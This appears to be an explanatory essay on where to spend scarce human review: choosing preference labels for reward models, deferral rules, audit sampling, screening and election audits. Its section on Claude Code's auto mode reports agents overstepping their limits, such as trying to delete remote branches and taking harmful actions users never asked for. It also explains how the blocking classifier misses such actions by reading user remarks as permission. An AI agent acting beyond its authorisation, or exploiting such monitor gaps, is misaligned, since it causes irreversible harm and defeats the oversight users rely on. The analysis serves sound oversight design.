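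The active rule helped prevent some runs from collapsing. When the smallest Gemma model learned harmlessness from randomly chosen pairs, its average score on seven general tests fell by 9.55 points with one judge and 12.35 with another. With the active rule, it rose by 0.06 points with the first judge and fell by 0.39 with the second. The random runs varied widely, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the average drop. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models. In some runs, a model won over 90% of comparisons according to a weak judge but lost more than ten points on the general tests, so a high win rate with that judge was a poor guide to whether the model had improved.

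The study is good evidence that random choice is a serious competitor, but it doesn't test the value of information. Entropy doesn't measure whether a label would improve the final model. A large difference in implied reward means the model already rates one response well above the other, so the label will often confirm that ranking. Oh and colleagues tested only this one active rule and note that much larger models might behave differently.

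### Labels near a tie

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs in nearly the opposite way. For each pair of responses, they estimate the difference in reward and put a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval is on one side of zero, they already know which response people prefer. Otherwise they measure how far the interval would have to shrink before they knew, and label the pair with the largest value of:

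half the interval's width − |estimated difference|

Suppose the estimated difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair of responses and 0.2 ± 0.6 for another. The first interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, so the ranking is already clear. The second runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so a label could settle which response is better. A rule based only on interval width would label the first pair instead.

The savings can be large in theory. One constructed problem has d unrelated comparisons, all of them clear except one with a small difference ε. A width-based rule needs roughly d/ε² labels because it spreads labels evenly across all comparisons. Zhao and Jun's rule needs roughly d + 1/ε². If d is 100 and ε is 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

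They also tested the rule on real human preferences from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless responses. They kept a language model with about 2 billion parameters fixed and trained only a final layer that turns its output into a reward. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than those trained with five other selection rules, including random choice. These models then picked the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models both rated these picks higher on average than the other rules' picks, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

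This rule chooses the labels that matter most if the decision is which response in each pair is better and every wrong answer is equally bad. Treating all errors as equally bad is questionable when the labels are used to train a policy. If two responses are nearly tied, a policy that prefers the wrong one is only slightly worse, so the rule may use many labels on distinctions that users would barely notice.

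Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should be judged on how accurately it compares the second-best response with the third, as well as on whether it identifies the best. This is reasonable if people will reuse the reward model for many purposes, but less convincing if they will only use it to pick one response out of eight. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it, which we would need to know to choose between the two standards.

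### Large savings from labelling as training goes on

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on fewer than 20,000 comparisons and matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000. At a minute per comparison, this would save about 3,000 hours of human work. The team expects a million labels to match a billion under the ordinary method, but this extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

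In the ordinary method, all the responses that people compare come from the original model. Asghari and colleagues instead update the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons and draw the next responses from the updated language model. Their reward model also estimates its own uncertainty, and they use that estimate to help choose which responses people compare. Finally, they add a small positive number to each training signal, because earlier versions of this kind of training improved for a while and then got much worse.

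The tenfold saving comes from this whole package, so choosing better queries can't take all the credit. Labelling responses from the current model is probably an important part. By the 2022 inequality, reward errors matter on the responses that the policies in question actually produce, and the current model's responses show what those are like. The experiment used a large reward model in place of human raters, so the saving might be smaller with real people, who disagree and make mistakes.

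Smaller studies also report gains. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared several ways of pairing responses. The best combined a Swiss tournament, which pairs responses with similar records, with an estimate of how informative each match would be. Its advantage was significant when few labels were available. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, added active query selection to the usual training process and report better results from fewer labels, including when fine-tuning a language model.

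Uncertainty seems most useful when it identifies questions that a better judge can answer. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a fast reward model for most comparisons and sent the uncertain ones to a slower, more capable AI judge. This gave more accurate preferences than sending the same number of comparisons at random, and it improved the language models trained on them. Only reducible uncertainty determined which comparisons were sent, since a stronger judge may not help much where people's preferences vary. The same method could send uncertain comparisons to a human expert instead.

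Any such rule depends on the quality of its uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier studies started from a general language model, but starting from a model that had already learned to predict preferences worked better. Some disappointing results for active selection may therefore reflect poor uncertainty estimates. This can't fully explain Oh and colleagues' result, because their rule didn't use an estimate of reducible uncertainty.

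### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so the reward model's mistakes about those responses probably do the most harm. Suppose a language model writes four responses with true values of 10, 9, 4 and 3, and the user sees the one a reward model scores highest. If the reward model swaps the order of the last two, the user still sees the best response. If it overrates the second by 1.5 points, the user sees a response worth 9 instead of 10. If it overrates the last by 8 points, that response gets the highest score, 11, and the user sees a response worth only 3.

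The dangerous response in this example is one of the worst, and it ranks first only because of the error. Labelling responses that people already know to be good would therefore miss it. People should instead check the responses that the reward model scores highly, particularly where its scores are uncertain.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the experiments above don't separate errors among the top responses from errors elsewhere. Some training methods also use the bottom of the ranking. For instance, Asghari and colleagues generate 16 responses to a prompt and train the language model on the contrast between those with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, so scoring a good response too low can also harm training.

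*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang and Tang, 2026) addresses the problem of a model ceasing to produce good responses. When labels are few, training can make an unfamiliar kind of response rare before anyone has found out how good it is. The paper's method adds a bonus for uncertain responses, so that the model keeps trying ones that may turn out to be valuable. Underrated responses need this kind of help because they disappear from the sample that people label. Overrated responses become more common as training continues, so people will probably label them eventually if they keep labelling the current model's responses.

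## Choosing which AI actions and outputs a person checks

Once an AI system is in use, a reviewer's verdict normally settles a single action or output, so the verdict's value is much easier to estimate than a training label's. Many deployed systems still use a simpler rule, a confidence cut-off. They act on the model's answer if the model's confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. Sayin, Yang and colleagues report in *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models* that most of the business deployments they have encountered work this way.

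### Where to put the cut-off

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best cut-off in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer causes a loss of e, a right answer causes none, and passing the case to a person costs s. If the model gives its top answer a probability of q, acting on that answer has an expected loss of (1 − q)e. The case should go to a person when this is more than s, which means when:

q < 1 − s/e

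Sayin and colleagues give the example of software that works out what a customer wants and starts an automatic process to deal with it. Suppose it costs $5 for a member of staff to read the request instead. If sending a customer down the wrong path costs $10, the software should be at least 50% confident before it acts without staff review. That cut-off rises to 90% if a mistake costs $50, and to 99% if it costs $500. A company therefore needs to know what a mistake would cost before it can tell whether 95% confidence is enough.

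When the two possible mistakes cause unequal losses, each answer needs its own confidence cut-off. For the payment-system updates, where a broken system costs $10,000 and a needless delay costs $100, a $10 review is worthwhile when the chance of harm is between 0.1% and 90%. Under a single 95% cut-off, an update that is 96% likely to be safe would run without review, at an expected loss of $400, while one that is 92% likely to be harmful would get a $10 review worth only $8.

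*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) gives an upper limit on the price of a handover when losses are unequal: the expected loss of blocking everything or of allowing everything, whichever is smaller. If 2% of updates break the payment system, the limit is $98, the average cost per update of blocking them all. This limit is right for a company that would send every case to a person, but a company that picks its cases can sensibly pay more. If only one update in 10,000 were harmful, the limit would fall to $1, yet a $10 review of an unusual update with a 5% chance of harm would still be worth $95.

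Losses also affect which model a company should use. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and a handover scores 0, so a model should hand over any case where its confidence is below 90%. Model X is right 90% of the time but reports 95% confidence in everything, so it never hands over a case and scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 on average. Model Y is right only 80% of the time, but it is certain, and correct, in 70% of cases and reports low confidence in the rest. It hands those over and scores 0.7. A company choosing by accuracy would pick X, because accuracy treats a wrong answer as no worse than a handover. On unfamiliar data, X might be right only 85% of the time and would then score −0.5, which is worse than handing over every case. In experiments, Sayin and colleagues likewise found that simple, decades-old models sometimes beat complex ones that were poorly calibrated.

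One way to set the losses is to ask the people affected. *How do you feel?* (2023) surveyed how people value right and wrong decisions by a hate-speech detector, then chose the cut-off for accepting its decisions that gave the highest total value. When the total included every surveyed value, the best policy was to accept all the decisions, but with a different way of counting, the best policy on unfamiliar data was to reject most of them. The best policy may therefore depend heavily on how one adds up the survey values. The model with the highest total value was also not the most accurate.

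### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every handover, as if people were equally good at every case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of such methods, notes that most research makes this assumption even though the price may vary in reality. David Madras, Toni Pitassi and Richard Zemel dropped it in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which set out an approach called *learning to defer*. The system sends a case to a person when:

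expected loss of the model's answer > expected loss of the person's answer + cost of the person's time

Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about whether a deliberately scrambled script is dangerous, and a reviewer would be right 65% of the time. The model is 90% likely to be right about whether anyone needs a certain folder, and the folder's owner would be right 99% of the time. A confidence cut-off of 80% sends the script to the reviewer and lets the model decide about the folder. Learning to defer lets the model decide about the script and sends the folder to its owner, as long as the burden of asking the owner is less than 9% of the loss from a mistake.

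Asking about the script has a negative value here because the person's answer replaces the model's. A Bayesian would instead weight and combine the two answers, so this doesn't contradict the theorem that free information never hurts a Bayesian. Deferring to the person is simpler and leaves one person clearly responsible for the decision, but it discards any information in the model's answer.

To train the deferral rule, a developer needs examples that include both the correct answer and a person's decision. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) showed how to train the model and the rule together by treating "ask the expert" as one more class the model can predict. The model can then specialize in the cases that people find hard. The method works best for tasks that people have done many times, such as reading X-rays. Few companies have thousands of recorded human verdicts on an AI agent's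 commands, and a rule learned from one team of reviewers may not suit another.

### What a limited number of reviews adds

Both rules identify the reviews that are worth their cost, but there may be more of those than anyone has time for. The company should then estimate the gain from each review, rank the cases by it, and work down the list until the reviewer's time runs out. If some reviews take longer than others, it should usually rank by gain per minute. For example, if checking an update takes half an hour and gains $98, it should wait if the reviewer could spend that time checking six settings changes for a gain of $40 each, or $240 in total.

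*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) distinguishes methods that set a price for each case handed to a person from methods that fix the share of cases handed over. A limit on the number of reviews can be converted into a price per review. Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 cases a day, and the twentieth most valuable review on a typical day is worth $12. Actions arrive throughout the day, so the reviewer can't rank them all before starting. But if the reviewer checks every case worth at least $12 as it arrives, they will see roughly the same 20 cases that a full ranking would have selected.

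A price cut-off lets the proportion of cases reviewed change with the work, unlike a fixed share. On a quiet day, a fixed share fills the reviewer's time with cases barely worth opening. When an agent is doing something unusually risky, sixty cases might each be worth more than $12 to review, and the company then has to raise the cut-off, find more reviewers or block the remaining cases until someone is free.

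*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* describes a curve that plots a system's accuracy against the share of cases it hands over to a person, as the developer varies the price of a handover. The curve makes it easy to find the cut-off for a new price. If the developer plots total loss instead of accuracy, the slope is the value of one more review, which the company can compare with a reviewer's wages.

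### Asking about part of a decision

Many decisions combine several factors, and an AI model may assess some of them well enough alone, so a person needn't take over the whole case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) work out which factors a person should assess when there is time for only a few.

In their main example, an AI model rates a scientific paper on ten aspects, such as originality and rigour, and a person can add their own assessment of some of them. The goal is to predict the paper's overall score with the smallest average squared error. If the best prediction is a weighted sum of all these ratings, the gain from asking a person about aspect j is:

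gain from j = β_j² × v_j

Here v_j is the variance left in the person's rating after accounting for the AI's ratings, and β_j is how much the predicted score changes for each point of difference between the person's rating and the rating predicted from the AI's. Because the loss is squared error, this gain is the value of information for someone whose action is to announce a score. The numbers below are invented to show how v_j and β_j interact.

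| Aspect | Weight (β) | Remaining variance (v) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigour | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Clarity | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Reproducibility | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Under the rule, a person checks rigour. Ranking by uncertainty alone would select clarity, which the AI judges badly but which hardly affects the score. Reproducibility affects the score most, so ranking by weight alone would select it even though the AI already judges it well.

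When a person can answer several questions, the simplest method is to ask about the aspects with the largest individual gains. This can waste questions when aspects overlap, since someone who has assessed a paper's rigour has partly assessed its experiments too. A *greedy* method picks the aspect with the largest gain, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total gain. Comparing every combination is better still, but feasible only when there are few aspects.

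Tan and colleagues tested the rule on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. When they asked the model GPT-5-mini for an overall score directly, its score differed from the reviewers' average by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model fitted to the AI's ratings of the ten aspects was off by about 0.7. Adding human input on one well-chosen aspect reduced the error to below 0.55.

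With GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1, two or three human assessments were enough to match a prediction from all ten, hence the paper's figure of 20 to 30% of the human information. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings were less accurate, so it needed four or five. The rules most often selected rigour and originality.

Ranking by weight alone did clearly worse. Averaged over budgets of one to five aspects, its error was 0.60 with GPT-5-mini and 0.71 with Gemini, compared with 0.52 and 0.56 for the best rule. Asking people about the aspects where the AI was likely to disagree with them most also did worse than the rules based on expected error, because a large disagreement may have little effect on the final score. These results are fairly direct evidence for weighing uncertainty by its effect on the outcome.

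Surprisingly, choosing different aspects for each paper did worse than choosing the same ones for all papers (0.54 and 0.52). The tailored rule had to learn how the gain from asking about each aspect varied with the AI's ratings, and a few thousand papers weren't enough to learn this well.

The experiment used finished reviews and did not put questions to reviewers. A language model extracted the "human" assessments from these reviews, and the method then predicted the scores that came with them. A reviewer who had considered only originality and rigour might have judged them differently. The saving in time would also be much smaller than the saving in information, because judging rigour requires reading most of the paper.

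The loss also leaves out the conference's decision, which is whether to accept the paper. Suppose papers need a 6 to get in. A one-point error could change the decision on a paper with a predicted score of 5.8 but not on one with a predicted score of 3, yet squared error treats the two errors alike. To make better decisions, the conference could ask nearly all its questions about papers near the cut-off.

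### Choosing by consequence in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode chooses which actions to check mainly by the damage they could do. Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because developers keep earlier versions and can undo the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one.

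The first two tiers don't depend on uncertainty, because Anthropic has in effect judged that a mistake there would cause too small a loss to justify a check, however likely the mistake is.

For the third tier, the classifier has more than twenty default rules. They cover actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, rely on code or services the user hasn't vouched for, or interfere with shared systems. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on software, and the agent tried to delete copies on a remote server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

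A blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. People therefore mostly see actions that the classifier has already stopped, and never see the dangerous ones it wrongly allows. As with the blocked payment updates, reviewing a stopped action can only prevent a needless delay. Repeated blocks make that delay worse, so it is sensible to call the user when they occur.

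When Anthropic tested the system on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier allowed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Asking the user would have been very valuable in these cases, because the potential loss was large and the user knew the answer.

The classifier's two stages also reflect a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Alone, the first stage would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. Together, the two stages block 0.4% of ordinary actions and miss 17% of dangerous ones. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through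 about 0.1 more dangerous actions. The second stage is therefore worthwhile unless a dangerous action is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a needless block. If a needless block costs ten cents in time and computing, the second stage is worthwhile for accidents that cost up to about $780. That may suit someone working on a personal website, but not a company whose agent can reach its customer database.

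### Auto mode in real use

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how harmful the agent's actions were and one for how explicitly the user had asked for them. On the harm scale, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

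Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity. It also did better in a controlled experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use. Suppose the pipeline flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because agents attempt more when nobody interrupts them. Serious harm would occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto-mode sessions, so manual approval would be slightly safer. Without the flagging rates, nobody outside the company can rule out that manual approval is safer.

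Users also chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they gave the agent. And the grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for an action, the judgement the classifier most often gets wrong. If both models misclassify the same remarks as permission, some of auto mode's failures won't appear in the figures.

Even if done perfectly, this comparison would test a classifier against users who approve nearly every request. Neither group of users had a system that asked them only about the actions it was unsure of, so the comparison can't show whether it is better to choose which actions to check by their consequences or by the system's uncertainty. The results are a good reason to doubt that asking about every action works, but weaker evidence for this particular way of asking about fewer.

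### Risk and uncertainty in breast screening

Breast screening provides better evidence about how to allocate checks, because doctors eventually learn which women had cancer. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a set of breast X-rays). Researchers have tried two ways of using AI to reduce this work, one based on the woman's cancer risk and the other on the AI's uncertainty.

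The Swedish MASAI trial used risk to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to standard double reading.

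RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how a Dutch team led by Sarah Verboom used an AI system's uncertainty to choose which mammograms radiologists read. The system estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was, which the team measured by entropy in the most suspicious part of the image. If the system was certain, it decided alone whether to call the woman back for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. The team applied this rule to 41,469 mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, using half to set the cut-offs and half to test them.

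The table compares each rule with standard double reading in the same study. The Swedish figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | Sweden: by risk | Sweden: standard | Netherlands: by uncertainty | Netherlands: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (Sweden) or mammograms (Netherlands) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
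| Recalls per 1,000 | 20.9 | 19.4 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Change in radiologists' readings | −44% | | −38% | |

The two rules send radiologists very different mammograms. In earlier studies of the AI system used in Sweden, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in the tenth of mammograms the AI rated riskiest, so the second reader sees most of the cancers. In the Dutch study, cancer was no more common among the uncertain mammograms (8.6 per 1,000) than among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). When the AI was certain, it alone caught 85.4% of the cancers, nearly as many as two radiologists did (88.9%). The uncertainty rule would therefore recall most of the women with cancer in this group without a radiologist reading their mammograms.

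The Dutch rule is closer to the value of information in this respect than the Swedish rule, which gives a mammogram with an obvious tumour two readings. A radiologist will almost always confirm the recall in such a case, so the reading changes little. Entropy may also have worked well in the Dutch study because of where the decision threshold was. The AI wouldn't have recalled two women with scores of 40 and 44, so its threshold was above 44. If the threshold was near 50, where entropy is usually highest, the most uncertain mammograms were also the ones nearest the threshold.

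The Swedish trial has the stronger design because it assigned women to procedures at random, so the procedure caused the increase in cancers found. The full results also include *interval cancers*, which doctors find between screening rounds and which the screening may have missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

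But the trial tested several changes at once. Radiologists in the AI group saw the risk scores, and for the top three scores they also saw marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the top 1% by risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Removing a second reader is unlikely to help find more cancers, so the increase probably came from the marks, the scores or the instructions. Allocating readings by risk could have caused radiologists to miss a few cancers, while the other changes helped them find a larger number.

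The 44% saving also followed mostly from the trial's design. If 90% of mammograms get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, a saving of 45%. The trial showed that radiologists could work this way, with the AI's help, without finding fewer cancers.

The Dutch study isolates the allocation rule better, because it kept the radiologists' original readings and changed only which ones counted. It therefore can't show how radiologists would behave if they read only the mammograms that were difficult for the AI. They might concentrate harder or tire sooner. In the test, the AI missed only one cancer that the radiologists had found, but the dataset contained 34 interval cancers, too few to detect a modest increase. The AI would also have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, and RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to look at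 their mammogram. Verboom has called for a prospective trial.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, by Amerigo Allegretto, describes a study published in March 2026 that used a risk rule. Radiologists skipped the two-thirds of mammograms that the AI rated as low risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by almost as much. To find out whether risk or uncertainty is the better guide, researchers would have to test a rule based on each with the same AI system and the same number of readings, which none of these studies did.

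## Choosing what to examine in an audit

In an audit, a single transcript matters only for what it adds to the conclusion about the whole system. That conclusion may be a quantity, such as the share of conversations in which a model gives wrong medical advice, or a verdict, such as whether the model is safe enough to release.

Suppose a company will release a model only if it fails in fewer than 5% of conversations. If 200 randomly chosen transcripts contain 40 failures, the true rate is probably between 15% and 26%. This estimate is rough, but the whole range is above 5%, so reading another thousand transcripts would be almost useless for the release decision. Those transcripts would be worth reading if the company also wanted to know whether the model fails more often than last year's.

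### Neyman allocation

In 1934, the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a sample between groups when the goal is an estimate. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) summarises it, the number of samples from each group should be proportional to N × S, where N is the group's size and S is the standard deviation within it. If each transcript either passes or fails, and a share p of the group fails, S is √(p(1 − p)).

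The rule minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a fixed number of reviews. A group that makes up a share W of all transcripts, has standard deviation S, and gets n reviews adds W²S²/n to that variance. One more review lowers this by about W²S²/n². The auditor should move reviews to the group where one more would lower the variance most, until the reduction is the same in every group. Then n is proportional to W × S, and therefore to N × S, because W is proportional to the group's size N.

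For example, an auditor has time to read 400 of 10,000 transcripts and wants to know the overall failure rate.

| | Customer chats | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts (N) | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Failure rate | 1% | 20% |
| Standard deviation (S) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| N × S | 800 | 800 |
| Reviews in proportion to size | 320 | 80 |
| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 200 | 200 |

Neyman allocation gives the coding sessions half the reviews, although they are a fifth of the transcripts. This lowers the standard error of the overall failure rate from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points. If reviews were allocated in proportion to each group's size, the auditor would have to read about 630 transcripts to match that precision.

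This split has the highest value of information if the auditor's loss is the squared error of the estimate. It doesn't reflect how bad the failures are. If the chats are about medicines and the coding sessions are students' exercises, the auditor may care much more about an error in the chats' failure rate, and should then give the chats more weight.

The auditor also has to know S before reading the transcripts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates it from a pilot sample of ten cases per group, then divides the remaining reviews by Neyman's rule. All ten cases can easily pass, which would suggest that the group doesn't vary, so the method adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) avoids a pilot by using a smaller model to estimate how variable each group will be. This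 reduced the mean squared error to about 84% of that from uniform sampling, almost as low as when using the true variability.

A model's guesses can also mislead. In one group of answers in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), the automatic scores were nearly all close to 1, which implied there was little left to learn. Neyman's rule therefore cut the group's quota from 25 human labels to five, even though people's verdicts on those answers still varied substantially.

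### How many labels does a better allocation save?

In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) study a company that wants to estimate the average answer to each of many questions. An AI model can predict everyone's answers cheaply, but collecting people's real answers is expensive. For each question, the company averages the AI's predictions, then corrects that average using the people for whom it also has real answers.

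The number of human answers a question needs depends on how much the AI's errors vary. If the AI overestimates every answer by exactly 10 points, a few human answers are enough to correct it. If it is 30 points too high for some people and 30 too low for others, the correction takes many more. Ye and colleagues measure this with A, the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If w is a question's importance and c is the price of one human answer, the best number of answers is proportional to:

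√(wA/c)

Nobody knows A at the start, so the method estimates it as answers come in. It first collects three human answers per question, then repeatedly picks the question where one more answer seems likely to reduce the error most for its price. Questions with few answers get a bonus in this selection, because their estimates of A are unreliable.

In the paper's simulation with 100 invented questions, the method matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On real survey data, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. The survey had 68 questions, each answered by 651 to 2,058 people, and GPT-4.1-mini had predicted each person's answers from their profile.

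One reason the saving was small is that the formula uses the square root of A. The hardest survey question had about ten times the A of the easiest, which justifies only about three times as many labels, so an equal split was already fairly good. The equal split was better than the new method when there were fewer than about 1,650 labels in total, or 24 per question. If the first few answers to a yes-or-no question happened to agree, the question looked easy, and the method stopped collecting labels for it too soon.

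The method did better when the questions differed in importance. When Ye and colleagues assigned invented weights to the survey questions, the method's weighted error was 3.2% to 15.4% lower than with an equal split. They justify the weights by arguing that a small error in an estimate causes a loss roughly proportional to its square, provided the loss changes smoothly. This reasoning is reasonable for deciding how much stock to order, but less suitable for a decision with a threshold, such as whether to release a model.

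*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also reports fairly small savings. It calculates that giving more human reviews to the group where an AI judge is less reliable saves at most 12.9%, even when the judge is far better in one group than the other.

### Material misstatements

Financial auditors have long used *materiality* to decide which errors matter. An error or omission in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and auditors give an opinion on whether the accounts are free of such misstatements. A wrong taxi receipt would matter to almost no investor, but $500,000 of invented sales might. Materiality therefore plays much the same role as decision relevance, except that the decisions are made by investors and lenders whom the auditor may never meet.

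An audit sample has to suit the audit's purpose. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling for listed companies, treats one sample as more efficient than another if it can achieve the same objectives with fewer items. To find large overstatements, auditors often sample dollars instead of invoices. Each dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, and the auditor checks the invoice it belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to be in the sample as a $1,000 one.

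Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $10 million across 5,000 invoices, and that a $500,000 overstatement would be material. An overstatement of that size would make 5% of the dollars false, so the chance that 60 randomly chosen dollars are all genuine would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Sixty checks therefore give about a 95% chance of finding a material overstatement. Auditors usually pick the dollars at even intervals, here every $166,667, so any invoice larger than that is certain to be in the sample. If the whole overstatement were in one $500,000 invoice, this method would always select it, while a random sample of 60 invoices would include it only 1.2% of the time.

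An auditor could use the same method on an AI agent that issues refunds, sampling its work by dollars refunded, but the method would have the same weakness. Sampling by recorded value finds amounts that are too high, but it tends to miss amounts that are too low, and it can't find a debt that nobody recorded. Similarly, an agent's most harmful action may be logged as a $0 change to a customer's settings.

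### Election audits that stop early

A *risk-limiting audit* checks whether the reported winner of an election really won. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot. The *risk limit* is the highest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result. Colorado began routine statewide audits of this kind in 2017, according to *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018).

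The best-known version, BRAVO, uses a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. In a two-candidate race with a reported margin of m (0.2 for a 60% to 40% result), the winner's share is (1 + m)/2 and the loser's is (1 − m)/2. The audit compares this reported result with a tie, in which each share is one half.

The officials keep a running score that starts at 1. They multiply it by (1 + m) for every ballot for the winner and by (1 − m) for every ballot for the loser. These factors show how much more or less likely each ballot is under the reported result than under a tie. If the race was really a tie, the average factor is:

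½(1 + m) + ½(1 − m) = 1

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, because otherwise the game would be profitable on average. So if the officials stop when the score reaches 1/α, the chance of wrongly confirming a tied race is at most α. The chance is lower if the reported winner really lost.

If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score grows with each ballot by an average of:

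(1 + m)/2 × ln(1 + m) + (1 − m)/2 × ln(1 − m) ≈ m²/2

It has to reach ln(1/α), so the number of ballots is roughly:

ln(1/α) ÷ (m²/2) = 2 ln(1/α)/m²

*DiffSum* (2015) gives the same estimate for BRAVO. With a risk limit of 10%, an audit takes about 115 ballots when the margin is 20% and about 11,500 when it is 2%. The approximation is good. *ClipAudit* (2017) compares the formula's prediction of 115 ballots with an average of 119 in experiments.

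The formula doesn't contain the number of voters, so 115 ballots would be enough for a small town or a large country. The sample size depends on how close the result is to the point where the verdict would change. Estimating the winner's share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, would take more than 9,000 ballots in either race. In the lopsided race, nearly all of those ballots would add precision that isn't needed to reach the verdict.

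Officials can examine even fewer ballots by comparing individual ballots with the voting machine's record of them, because a few matches are strong evidence that the machine counted correctly. In Georgia's 2022 audit, officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards by hand in whole batches. Stark (2023) estimates that checking individual cards would have required only about 1,300.

Calculating the value of information requires an estimate of how bad it would be to certify the wrong winner, but setting a risk limit doesn't. This helps when the public has to accept the audit, since the two parties are unlikely to agree on that estimate. Someone still has to choose the limit, though, and lowering it from 10% to 1% doubles the number of ballots auditors have to examine.

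### Tax audits and the problem with targeted samples

Tax authorities want both to correct individual returns and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. The US Internal Revenue Service scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and its auditors concentrate on those with high scores. It also audits a random sample. The random audits recover less money per hour, but the agency can use them to estimate total unpaid tax and improve its scores.

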